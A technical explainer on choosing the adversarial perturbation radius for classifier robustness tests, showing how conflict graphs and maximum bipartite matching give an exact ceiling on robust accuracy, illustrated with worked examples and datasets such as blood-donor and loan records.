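# Choosing the adversarial perturbation radius with accuracy ceilings

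## What the perturbation radius is and why its choice matters

The perturbation radius, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that an attacker may make to an input in a robustness test of a classifier. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph. A robustness test measures how often the classifier's answers stay right when someone deliberately alters the input. Whoever runs the test chooses ε, and a bad choice can make the result meaningless.

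### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known case is a picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved every pixel value by 0.007, up or down, whichever direction increased the model's error. GoogLeNet now answered "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. (The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the pair with these figures.)

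They explain why such a small perturbation is enough using a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, so it can be large for an image, which has a great many input values, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

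Tabular data can have adversarial examples too. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) describes a toy fraud detector with two features, the transaction amount and the device that sent it. The fraudster starts with a $200 payment from an Android phone and changes the entries until the detector stops flagging the payment.

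A small change is much harder to define for tabular data than for images. Every number in an image measures the colour of a pixel, and the human eye gives a rough standard for how much change is too much. No such standard exists for raising $200 to $201, or to $2,000, let alone for swapping an Android phone for an iPhone. Kireev and colleagues conclude that deciding how large a change is acceptable requires domain knowledge.

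### The box around an input

A norm measures the overall size of a change to many features as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single feature. If an attacker turns the input x into x′, the size of the change is the maximum of |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| over all features j. With a perturbation radius of ε, the attacker can reach any input in a box centred on x with sides of length 2ε. Every feature can change by the full ε at the same time, whereas under the Euclidean norm (L2), a larger change in one feature limits how much the others can change.

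Boxes suit decision trees particularly well. A decision tree is a flowchart of threshold questions, such as "is X at most 0.9?". Vos (2025) points out in *Decision Tree Learning* that such questions also cut the input space into boxes.

Robust accuracy, which some papers call adversarial accuracy, is the share of samples whose whole box receives the correct label. For a classifier C and n samples xᵢ with true classes yᵢ:

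$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : C(x')=y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

*Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) gives a small example with three samples, at (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3), and an ε of 0.2. The tree splits once, on whether the first feature is above or below a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. In that feature, the samples' boxes run from 0 to 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.6 to 1. The outer two boxes each stay on one side of the threshold, and the tree labels both samples correctly. The middle box crosses the threshold, so the attacker can move that sample to the side with the wrong label, which leaves a robust accuracy of two out of three.

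If the model misclassifies any point in the box, the sample counts as an error. At ε = 0 the box contains only the input, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, a given model's robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

Small perturbations can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In a toy dataset from Vos, a decision tree that splits only on Y ≤ 0.15 classifies 80% of the points correctly, but small perturbations reduce this to 0% because every correctly classified point lies close to the line Y = 0.15. A tree that splits only on X ≤ 0.9 starts at 70% and stays there when an attacker can move each point anywhere within a box of radius 0.1. One can train for this robustness directly by choosing the parameters θ that minimise the average worst-case loss within each box, min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where δ is the attacker's change, ε is the radius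 and L is the loss. The choice of ε therefore affects the trained model as well as the robustness test.

### Why ε means nothing without a scale

An ε of 0.1 can be a tiny or an enormous change, depending on the units of the features. Tests of tabular models commonly use min-max scaling, which subtracts a feature's smallest value and divides by its range, so that each feature runs from 0 to 1. Vos and Verwer use it, as do He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) in *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular models. On that scale, ε = 0.1 is a tenth of each feature's range.

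A tenth sounds modest. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Blood Transfusion Service Center* (2008) holds records of 748 blood donors in Hsin-Chu, Taiwan, and the task is to predict who gave blood in March 2007. Converted back into the original units, the radius looks like this:

| Feature | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | ε = 0.1 equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since last donation | 0.03 | 74.4 | 9.74 | 7.4 months |
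| Number of donations | 1 | 50 | 5.51 | 4.9 donations |
| Total blood given (c.c.) | 250 | 12,500 | 1,378.68 | 1,225 c.c. |
| Months since first donation | 2.27 | 98.3 | 34.42 | 9.6 months |

The average donor has given blood five or six times, and this attacker may add or remove almost five donations. Total blood in the table is evidently 250 c.c. times the number of donations, since the minimum, maximum and mean all have that ratio. But the box lets the attacker raise the number of donations while lowering the volume, which describes a donor who cannot exist. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that perturbations built from standard norms frequently break such constraints in real tables.

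Under min-max scaling, the size of the change that ε allows also depends heavily on the most extreme row. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, study loan applicants who misstate their details, using about 396,000 Lending Club loans. The mean annual income in the raw data is about $74,000 and the largest is $8.7 million. Scaled on that raw range, ε = 0.1 would let an applicant overstate income by about $870,000, nearly twelve times the mean. Niewzwaag and colleagues sensibly filter out implausible values before scaling, but the income change that ε = 0.1 allows then depends on where they set the filter.

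Images are simpler, but their radii can be compared only after accounting for the pixel scale and the kind of image. A standard 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. After division by 255, a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows a change of up to eight grey levels in either direction. The 0.007 in the panda picture corresponds to one level because GoogLeNet converts images to a different numerical range. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be nearly two levels. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues use ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That is a quarter of the full range, which they justify by arguing that each pixel in effect records ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits.

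### Clean accuracy, attack results and the best possible score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because a box contains infinitely many points. Most studies therefore run an attack, an algorithm that searches the box for a point the model misclassifies. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes one step of size ε. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps from a random starting point and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it.

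If the search finds a misclassified point, the sample counts as an error. Otherwise it counts as robust, even though the search may have missed such a point. A score under a particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and it can be far too high if the attack is weak. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that standard evaluations cannot separate the two.

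In the credit-scoring study, Niewzwaag and colleagues trained a transformer, a type of neural network, on ordinary loan data and got a clean accuracy of 82.6%. After training on attacked data, transformers reached 86.8% to 89.8% on test data altered by the two gradient methods. But a model's true robust accuracy can never exceed its own clean accuracy, because the set of inputs the attack may choose from includes the unaltered one. Unless the retraining raised clean accuracy by several points, the attacked rows were easier for these models than the originals, and the scores are not worst-case scores.

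For some models a tester can avoid the problem. Each leaf, or endpoint, of a single decision tree covers a box, so the tester only has to check whether the sample's box overlaps any leaf with the wrong label. Vos notes that this takes time proportional to the number of leaves. For ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees, exact checking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but an optimisation solver can often do it when the trees are small. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that a simple greedy search on trees was worse than such an exact method at finding small perturbations. Exact checking is usually impractical for typical neural networks, so testers rely on attacks.

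The best robust accuracy any classifier could achieve depends on the data and the radius, not on a particular model. Suppose a tree has a clean accuracy of 90% and a true robust accuracy of 70%. The training method is poor if another classifier could achieve 90% robust accuracy at the same radius, but it has almost no room to improve if none could exceed 71%. Clean accuracy and attack results cannot distinguish these cases, but Vos and Verwer show that one can compute a ceiling on robust accuracy without training any model.

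### The majority share

A score also needs a floor for comparison, which is the majority share, the fraction of samples in the most common class. Among the 748 blood donors, 76.2% did not give blood in March 2007. A program that answers "will not donate" to every input therefore scores 76.2% but identifies none of the people who did donate.

This useless program loses no accuracy in a robustness test, because it gives the same answer for every input. Its robust accuracy is 76.2% whether ε is 0.01, 0.1 or 1. A robust accuracy of 76% on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything. It would be some evidence on the banknote-authentication dataset that Vos and Verwer also use, where the majority class makes up only 55.5% of the samples.

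In the loan data, roughly 80% of the borrowers repaid, so the clean accuracies of 82.2% to 82.6% are only two or three points better than predicting that everyone repays. Niewzwaag and colleagues chose a radius by testing several values with an attacker who could alter any feature. Projected gradient descent cut accuracy to 78% at ε = 0.05, to 76% at 0.1 and to 60% at 0.4. They settled on 0.1 as a mid-range setting that lowered accuracy without making the model collapse, but at that radius the model was already less accurate than predicting that everyone repays.

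In fairness, they weight training towards catching defaults, which lowers plain accuracy somewhat, and they rank models mainly by a measure less sensitive to the class imbalance. In their main experiments, the attacker can also change only details that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, and the attacks do less damage. Still, choosing a radius by how much the attack harms one model doesn't show how well a better model could have done.

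Other studies fix their radii in advance. He et al. use the same values of ε, from 0 to 1, on all eleven of their datasets to trace how models degrade. At ε = 1 the attacker can set a scaled numerical feature to any value in its range, which on a purely numerical table is enough to defeat every model whose predictions vary. Vos and Verwer write that earlier work on robust trees, including their own, chose the attacker's strength arbitrarily, which limits the value of its comparisons between algorithms. If the radius is too small, the attacker makes no difference to the learning problem, and if it is too large, the best available model always predicts the most common class. The question for each dataset is therefore which radii allow a robustness test to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

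## How the accuracy ceiling is computed

The accuracy ceiling is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can reach on a given set of samples at a given radius. When the data has two classes, a tester can compute it exactly from the distances between samples. The tester finds the pairs in which no classifier can get both samples right at that radius, then works out how many errors those pairs force.

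### When two samples conflict

Two samples conflict when they belong to different classes and their boxes share at least one point. The attacker can move either sample to that point. A classifier gives the point a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two samples, so at most one can count as robustly correct.

Whether two boxes meet depends on one distance. In feature j, the boxes around x and z cover intervals that reach ε to either side of xⱼ and zⱼ. These intervals meet exactly when xⱼ and zⱼ differ by at most 2ε, and the boxes meet when the intervals meet in every feature. Two samples of different classes therefore conflict when

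$$\|x-z\|_\infty\le 2\varepsilon .$$

The threshold is 2ε because each sample can move by up to ε, so the two can meet halfway. For example, samples at 0.30 and 0.36 are 0.06 apart, so a radius of 0.03 is enough to move both to 0.33. A distance of exactly 2ε counts as a conflict because a robust classifier must also be correct on the boundary of the box.

The factor of 2 in the 2ε rule depends on the attacker. Vos and Verwer allow separate limits on how far a feature can fall and how far it can rise, so two intervals meet when their values differ by at most the sum of the limits. If loan applicants would overstate their income by up to ε but never understate it, the limits are 0 and ε, and two applicants conflict only if their incomes are within ε of each other. Applying the 2ε rule to this attacker would count conflicts that don't exist and could make the computed ceiling too low.

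### From conflicts to errors

The conflict graph has one vertex for each sample and an edge between every two samples that conflict. Every edge joins a sample of one class to a sample of the other, so the graph is bipartite.

Counting the edges, or the samples that have an edge, overstates how many errors a classifier must make. Suppose one sample of class A conflicts with five samples of class B. That makes five edges and six samples in conflict, but a classifier can get all five B samples right by making one error, on the A sample.

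The right thing to count is a matching, a set of edges that share no vertex. Let M be the number of edges in a maximum matching, the largest one the graph contains, and let n be the number of samples. Then

$$\text{ceiling}(\varepsilon)=1-\frac{M(\varepsilon)}{n}.$$

One half of the proof shows that no classifier can score above 1 − M/n. Any classifier makes at least one error on each of the M matched pairs, and no sample belongs to two pairs, so it makes at least M errors in total. The argument works for any matching, but the largest one gives the tightest limit.

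Vos and Verwer word this result a little loosely. In Theorem 2, they describe the maximum matching itself as giving the upper bound on accuracy, but the size of the matching is a number of errors (two, in the small drawing with their proof). Dividing that number by n and subtracting the result from 1 gives the accuracy. They also call the result only an upper bound, though it is the maximum achievable accuracy, because some classifier always reaches it.

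### Ten samples worked by hand

Take ten samples with a single feature:

- Class A (six samples): 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80
- Class B (four samples): 0.36, 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00

The closest points from different classes are 0.55 and 0.60, which are 0.05 apart. Below a radius of ε = 0.025, no boxes of opposite classes meet, so a perfect score is possible. As the radius grows, conflicts appear between the closest pairs first.

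| Radius ε | A maximum matching (A sample – B sample) | M | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.025 | none | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.025 to just under 0.03 | 0.55–0.60 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.03 to just under 0.05 | 0.55–0.60, 0.30–0.36 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 to just under 0.175 | 0.55–0.60, 0.30–0.36, 0.80–0.90 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 0.175 and above | 0.20–0.36, 0.30–0.60, 0.55–0.90, 0.80–1.00 | 4 | 0.6 |

The ceiling stays at 0.7 between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.175, although six more conflicts appear. At ε = 0.10, there are seven conflicts involving eight of the ten samples. But 0.90 and 1.00 both conflict only with 0.80, and a matching can use 0.80 only once, so at most three of the four B samples can have a partner.

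This changes at ε = 0.175, when 0.90 comes into conflict with 0.55. Adding a fourth pair now requires rearranging the first three. The pairs (0.80, 0.90), (0.55, 0.60) and (0.30, 0.36) become (1.00, 0.80), (0.90, 0.55), (0.60, 0.30) and (0.36, 0.20). Together, the old and new pairs form an augmenting path, which starts and ends at unmatched samples and alternates between edges outside the matching and edges inside it. Swapping the two kinds of edge always gains one pair.

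All four B samples now have partners, so M cannot increase. The ceiling stays at 0.6 for any larger radius, and a classifier that always predicts A achieves exactly this accuracy.

### A classifier that reaches the ceiling

The matching shows only that no classifier can exceed an accuracy of 1 − M/n. The other half of the proof constructs a classifier that reaches this accuracy, using a vertex cover, which is a set of samples that includes at least one end of every edge.

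Removing a vertex cover leaves samples with no conflicts, so no remaining box of class A intersects a remaining box of class B. A classifier can therefore answer A throughout the A boxes and B throughout the B boxes, with any answer elsewhere. This classifier can make errors only on the samples in the cover, so a smaller cover gives a higher minimum accuracy.

A cover needs at least M samples, because it must include one from each matched pair. By König's theorem, M samples are also enough in a bipartite graph. *Hall's marriage theorem* (2025) credits the result to König and Egerváry, who both proved it in 1931. König's paper, which Szárnyas translated in *Graphs and matrices* (2020), contains a short proof that also shows how to build the cover.

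The procedure starts with a maximum matching and the A samples that have no partner in it. From each of these samples, it follows every walk that crosses to a B sample along an edge outside the matching, returns to that sample's partner along the matched edge, and repeats. From each matched pair, it then selects the B sample if some walk reaches it and the A sample otherwise. This gives M samples.

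To check that they cover every conflict, take any edge between an A sample a and a B sample b. König goes through four cases, which fold into two:

- Some walk reaches b. Then b must have a partner, because otherwise the walk would be an augmenting path and the matching could grow. The cover therefore contains b.
- No walk reaches b. Then a must have a partner, because otherwise the edge from a to b would itself be a walk. No walk reaches that partner either, since it could continue through a to b. The cover therefore contains a.

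For the ten samples at ε = 0.16, the matching pairs 0.30 with 0.36, 0.55 with 0.60, and 0.80 with 0.90. The A samples at 0, 0.10 and 0.20 have no partner. A walk can go from 0.20 to 0.36, then to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.55, where it ends because 0.55 conflicts only with 0.36 and 0.60. No walk reaches 0.90, so the cover is 0.36, 0.60 and 0.80.

Without those three, the A samples all lie at or below 0.55 and the B samples lie at 0.90 and 1.00. A classifier that answers A below 0.725, halfway between 0.55 and 0.90, and B above it gets seven of the ten samples right. The boxes around 0.55 and 0.90 do not touch this threshold until ε = 0.175, so the classifier attains the ceiling of 0.7 for ε from 0.05 to just under 0.175.

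A single threshold at 0.85 is a poor choice at smaller radii, scoring 0.8 at every radius below 0.05. Reaching 0.9 at ε = 0.027 takes three thresholds, for example by answering A below 0.33, B from 0.33 to 0.44, A from 0.44 to 0.85 and B above 0.85. This classifier gets only the sample at 0.60 wrong. But at ε = 0.10 it scores just 0.5, because the boxes around 0.30, 0.36, 0.80 and 0.90 now cross its thresholds. The ceiling curve, which plots the ceiling against the radius, therefore gives the score of the best classifier at each radius, and that classifier can change with the radius.

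Drawing thresholds by hand is impractical with many features, but a nearest-neighbour classifier can replace them. It keeps only the samples outside the cover and gives each input the label of the closest kept sample in the L-infinity norm. Suppose an attacker moves a kept sample x to x′, at most ε away. Every kept sample of the other class is more than 2ε from x, and so more than ε from x′. The closest kept sample to x′ therefore has the right label.

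This classifier uses the labels of the samples it is scored on, which a model in a fair test cannot do. The ceiling is an upper limit on accuracy for those samples, not a prediction of a trained model's accuracy on new ones.

### The algorithm and its cost

The calculation for one radius has four steps:

1. Put the features on the scale in which ε is stated, and split the samples by class.
2. Compute the L-infinity distance between every sample of one class and every sample of the other.
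3. Keep the pairs at a distance of at most 2ε as the edges of the conflict graph.
4. Run a maximum-matching solver on the graph to get M, and report 1 − M/n.

For the 748 blood donors, step 2 produces roughly 101,000 distances. The largest dataset that Vos and Verwer use, on wine quality, has 6,497 samples and 11 features. Because 63.3% of the samples are in the larger class, step 2 produces about 9.8 million distances, which fit comfortably in memory.

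A matching solver starts from some matching and looks for augmenting paths until none are left. Finding them one at a time takes on the order of m·n steps for a graph with m edges and n vertices. The standard choice is the Hopcroft-Karp algorithm of 1973, which finds many short augmenting paths in each pass. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) give its running time as O(m√n) in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. Even if every opposite-class pair in the wine data conflicted, m√n would be about 800 million, which an ordinary computer can handle. Yang and colleagues point out that the graph usually has far fewer edges at small radii. If the number of edges grows only in proportion to n, the running time grows roughly as n to the power 1.5.

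Theorists have since found faster methods. *Maximum Bipartite Matching in $n^{2+o(1)}$ Time via a Combinatorial Algorithm* (2024) describes flow-based algorithms whose running time is almost linear in the number of edges, and adds a simpler algorithm that is about as fast on dense graphs. These methods speed up the accuracy ceiling computation only to a limited extent, because comparing every pair of samples in step 2 already takes time proportional to n² times the number of features.

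A cruder shortcut is to go through the conflicts once and add each pair whose two samples are both still unpaired. This always finds at least half as many pairs as a maximum matching and gives a valid upper limit on robust accuracy, but the limit can be too high. In the ten-sample example at ε = 0.175, taking the closest pairs first yields 0.55–0.60, 0.30–0.36 and 0.80–0.90. No more pairs can then be added, because the only sample that conflicts with 1.00 is already paired. The shortcut gives a limit of 0.7, but the ceiling is 0.6. Software documentation calls a matching that cannot be extended "maximal" and the largest possible one "maximum". Computing the ceiling requires a maximum matching.

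A new conflict appears only when 2ε reaches the distance between two samples of opposite classes, so the curve can change only at half of such a distance. The ten samples form 24 opposite-class pairs with 19 different distances, but only four of those distances produce a step.

Running the solver at every candidate radius is unnecessary. M never falls as ε grows, and it cannot exceed the size of the smaller class, so the curve for the blood donors has at most 178 steps, one for each person who gave blood. A bisection search, which repeatedly halves the list of candidate radii, finds each step in about 17 runs of the solver, or about 3,000 runs in total instead of up to 101,000. For a plot, a grid of a hundred radii is normally enough, because the ceiling between two neighbouring grid points lies between the values computed at them.

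Whole-number columns in real tables produce many pairs of samples the same distance apart, so the curve can drop by several samples at once. A rounding error at the exact radius of such a drop can put all the tied pairs on the wrong side of the 2ε test, so it is safer to evaluate the ceiling slightly to either side of the drop.

Tables made up entirely of yes-or-no features are a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues note that any two different rows of zeros and ones are exactly 1 apart in the L-infinity norm, so only identical rows with different labels conflict when ε is below 0.5. At 0.5, every opposite-class pair conflicts, so M equals the size of the smaller class and the ceiling drops to the majority share, with no radius that gives a ceiling in between. Yang and colleagues avoid this by first converting the data to continuous features with a method like principal component analysis,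 which replaces the original columns with weighted combinations of them. But ε then measures a change in those combinations, which is harder to relate to changes an attacker could make to the original table.

### From pruning data to choosing radii

The matching calculation predates its use on adversarial attacks. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013), which Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer first presented at a conference in 2010, uses it to study smooth classifiers, which compute a score for each input and answer according to its sign. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the score may change with distance. If two samples of opposite classes are closer than 2/L, the score cannot get from −1 to +1 between them, and the classifier must fail on at least one.

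The paper builds the same two-sided graph and uses König's theorem to find the smallest vertex cover by solving a matching problem. Setting L = 1/ε gives the conflict graph, except for pairs exactly 2ε apart. To get the best guarantee for new data, the paper balances training errors against smoothness. This involves computing the number of errors at every distance where it can change, which amounts to computing a ceiling curve. *Nearly optimal classification for semimetrics* (2015) extends the approach to looser notions of distance, again by adding edges to a graph as the required separation grows and counting how many points must be removed.

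Kontorovich and Weiss (2014), in *A Bayes consistent 1-NN classifier*, turned the method into a simple procedure that builds the graph, deletes a minimum vertex cover and classifies new inputs by their nearest neighbour among the remaining samples. They proved that, with a suitable rule for choosing the separation, the error rate approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows. Plain nearest-neighbour classification with a single neighbour has no such guarantee.

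Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, brought matching to adversarial robustness. They showed that a classifier using a fixed number of neighbours loses all its robustness as the data grows wherever the true label is uncertain, because samples of both classes end up arbitrarily close to any given point. Their remedy is to prune the training data until opposite labels are more than a distance r apart. (Their r is a distance between samples, so it corresponds to 2ε.)

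Their algorithm first marks the samples with reliable labels, because simply keeping the largest separated subset has, in their view, "poor stability properties" even in large samples. A sample is marked if its label agrees with a clear majority of its neighbours and if every sample within r passes the same check with the same label. With the settings in their experiments and 2,000 training points, this means checking roughly 160 neighbours and requiring more than 95% of them to agree. The algorithm then solves a matching problem to keep as many of the other samples as it can. Because it must also keep every marked sample, it can delete more than M samples.

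Wang and colleagues tested the pruned classifier on three datasets against attackers with full knowledge of the model. On a synthetic two-dimensional dataset and on measurements of abalone shells, it beat ordinary nearest neighbours and two adversarially trained versions at every attack radius. On images of the digits 1 and 7, it was slightly worse at small radii and better at large ones.

Yang and colleagues dropped the constraint. Their method, adversarial pruning, deletes a minimum vertex cover of the conflict graph and trains any nearest-neighbour or tree-based classifier on the remaining samples. The fraction of samples remaining is exactly the accuracy ceiling of the training set, although they use the samples themselves and not the fraction. They also justify pruning theoretically, as a finite-data approximation to the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy on the whole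 population.

Around the same time, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derived the same kind of limit using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

Vos and Verwer cite Wang and colleagues for the matching approach but leave the training data unchanged. For each dataset, they compute the ceiling over a range of radii and use the resulting curve to choose their test radii before comparing any algorithms.

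## When a radius has no effect and when predicting the majority class is optimal

A ceiling curve can be flat at both ends. At small radii, the ceiling may be the same as with no attacker, and these radii form the no-effect range. At large radii, the ceiling equals the majority share, so no classifier can beat one that always predicts the most common class. These radii form the majority-optimal range. In the ten-sample example, the no-effect range runs from 0 to just under 0.025, and the majority-optimal range starts at 0.175.

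Neither range can have gaps, because M never decreases as ε grows. A tester therefore needs only the radius where the first range ends and the radius where the second begins, and can find both by bisection.

### Where the no-effect range ends

The class separation, r, is the smallest distance between two samples of different classes. The accuracy ceiling is 100% until the perturbation radius, ε, reaches r/2, when the first conflict appears. If r is greater than zero, the no-effect range is therefore exactly the radii below r/2.

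*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) gives the corresponding condition for a whole population instead of a finite sample. A classifier can have zero error under attack only if the regions where the two classes occur are at least 2ε apart.

In a finite sample, r depends on a single pair of rows, so one mislabelled row can make it tiny. The first conflict also lowers the ceiling only slightly, by about 0.015 percentage points on the wine data, which has 6,497 samples. A radius just outside the no-effect range may therefore be almost as uninformative as one inside it. Even inside that range, where a perfect score is possible, trained models can fail badly.

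### Identical rows with different labels

The r/2 rule fails when a table contains two rows with the same features and different labels. The class separation is then zero, and the two rows conflict even at ε = 0. Vos and Verwer note in passing that 100% accuracy without an attacker is possible in theory only if no such rows exist.

The ceiling at ε = 0 is easy to compute without a matching solver. Sort the rows into groups with identical features, and suppose that group g contains a_g rows of one class and b_g rows of the other. A classifier gives the whole group one label, so it makes at least min(a_g, b_g) errors there, and it can achieve that number by choosing the group's more common label. Therefore

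$$\text{ceiling}(0)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_g \min(a_g,b_g).$$

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), a paper on interpretable models, uses the same count as a lower limit on the error of a rule list, a chain of if-then rules that ends in a default answer. The paper's groups can be larger because they contain all samples that satisfy exactly the same candidate conditions, even if their features differ.

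The blood-donor table has many contradictory rows, which have the same features but different labels. Rasool's *Blood Transfusion Service Center Data Set* reproduces all 748 rows of the table, with the features rounded to whole numbers. More than thirty donors had given blood exactly once, four months earlier. Eight of them gave blood again in March 2007 and the rest did not, so any classifier makes at least eight errors on this group. Over the whole table the minimum is 51 errors, which limits accuracy to 697/748, or 93.2%, even without an attack.

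A radius has to count as having no effect when the ceiling equals its value at ε = 0, rather than 100%, because the ceiling for the blood-donor data is below 100% even at ε = 0. By this definition, the dataset has a very short no-effect range. After min-max scaling, the smallest difference between two distinct rows is one month in the time since the first donation, or 1/96 of that feature's range. No new conflict can appear until ε reaches half of this, about 0.0052. At that radius, two donors with different labels come into conflict. Both last gave two months ago and have given five times, but one started 33 months ago and the other 34. Neither has an identical row of the opposite class, so the matching grows at that radius.

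When the data contain duplicates, M(ε) doesn't always grow at the first new conflict. Suppose an A sample and a B sample are identical, and a second A sample lies 0.01 away. At ε = 0.005 the second A sample also conflicts with the B sample, but a classifier that misclassifies the B sample still makes only one error. The no-effect range can therefore extend past the first new conflict, so the safe procedure is to compare M(ε) with M(0) directly.

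Contradictory rows lower the accuracy ceiling much less in other tables. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, audits a widely used table of 7,043 telephone customers, where the task is to predict who will cancel. Eighteen combinations of feature values occur with both labels, from which Roy estimates a ceiling of 1 − 18/7,043, or 99.74%, assuming one error per combination. No combination occurs more than four times, so each forces one or two errors, and the exact ceiling is between 99.49% and 99.74%.

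Roy treats the figure as an estimate because a model could exceed it on a particular test split. This can happen because a split may contain only one of two contradictory rows, but no classifier can exceed the exact ceiling on the full table.

Contradictory copies can lower test accuracy without lowering the test set's ceiling when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines the UCR archive, a collection of time-series datasets, for test series that also occur in the training data. On the Strawberry dataset, a classifier called MiniRocket gets none of these repeated series right, compared with 98.6% of the others. On ElectricDevices, it gets 36.5% of the repeated series right and 75.2% of the others. The paper attributes both gaps to repeated series with conflicting labels. A conflict graph built from the test set alone has no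 edge between a test series and its training copy, so the ceiling can be near 100% even if the model learned the wrong label for some of the series.

### Hall's condition

However large the radius, the accuracy ceiling is at least the majority class's share, because perturbing the input can't change the prediction of a classifier that always predicts that class. The ceiling equals that share when no other classifier has higher accuracy under attack.

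Let W be any set of minority samples, and let N(W) be the set of majority samples that conflict with at least one sample in W. Compared with always predicting the majority class, a classifier that predicts the minority class only inside the boxes around W gains the samples in W as correct classifications and loses those in N(W). It therefore classifies more samples correctly if W is larger than N(W).

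No classifier can find a better kind of trade. Take any classifier, and let W be the minority samples that it gets right throughout their boxes. It must get every sample in N(W) wrong, so its net gain over the constant answer is at most |W| − |N(W)|. It follows that

$$\text{ceiling}(\varepsilon)=\text{majority share}+\frac{1}{n}\max_{W}\bigl(|W|-|N(W)|\bigr),$$

where W may be empty, so the maximum is never negative. (Graph theorists call this maximum the deficiency of the graph.) The ceiling equals the majority share exactly when

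$$|N(W)|\ge |W|\quad\text{for every set } W \text{ of minority samples.}$$

This is Hall's condition, which Philip Hall proved in 1935 to hold exactly when every sample on one side can be matched to a different sample on the other. Predicting the majority class is therefore optimal exactly when every minority sample can be matched to a different majority sample that it conflicts with.

Predicting the majority class can be suboptimal even when every minority sample has a conflict. In the ten-sample example, each of the four minority samples has at least one conflict from ε = 0.10 onwards, yet the ceiling remains at 0.7 until ε reaches 0.175. This is because the minority samples in W = {0.90, 1.00} conflict only with 0.80, so a classifier can predict B in their two boxes and gain two samples while losing one, compared with always predicting the majority class. At ε = 0.175, 0.90 also conflicts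 with 0.55, so predicting B in those boxes gains two samples and loses two. No other set does better, so the ceiling drops to the majority share of 0.6.

A quick check still gives a lower bound on the radius where the majority-optimal range starts. For each minority sample, we measure the distance to the nearest majority sample, and the bound is half the largest of these distances. It is 0.10 in the example, but the range may start well above that.

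Testing Hall's condition set by set is infeasible on real data, since the 178 donors in the smaller class form 2¹⁷⁸ sets. One run of the matching solver is enough, because the condition holds exactly when M equals the size of the smaller class. If M is smaller, the kind of walk that builds the vertex cover can start from a minority sample without a partner. The minority samples it can reach, including the first, form a set W with more members than N(W), so classifying W correctly and N(W) incorrectly gives higher accuracy than always predicting the majority class. In the example at ε = 0.16, the walk starts at 1.00, goes to 0.80 and then to its partner 0.90, and can reach nothing else, so W is {1.00, 0.90} and N(W) is {0.80}. A tester can use this to see which few rows keep the ceiling above the majority share.

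Inside the majority-optimal range, other classifiers can tie with the constant answer. At exactly ε = 0.175, the earlier single-threshold classifier, which predicts B from 0.725 upwards, also has a robust accuracy of 0.6. It gets the samples at 0.90 and 1.00 right but those at 0.55 and 0.80 wrong. On clean data it scores 0.7 and recognises two of the four B samples, while the constant answer recognises none. Comparing robust accuracy at this radius would give no reason to prefer either classifier.

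### Why a radius of 0.5 is always too large

When every feature runs from 0 to 1, predicting the majority class is optimal for any dataset at a radius ε of 0.5 or more, and possibly at smaller radii. Two values of a feature differ by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the boxes around any two samples meet. Every minority sample then conflicts with every majority sample and can be paired with any of them, so Hall's condition holds.

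A second proof does not use matching. The point whose features all equal 0.5 is at most 0.5 from every sample in every feature, so every box contains it. The attacker can move every sample to that point. The classifier gives that point a single label and misclassifies all samples of the other class, so predicting the larger class is optimal.

When every feature in a dataset is yes-or-no, the range of radii that have no effect can end at 0.5, exactly where the range that makes predicting the majority class optimal begins. In that case, choosing a smaller radius would not help.

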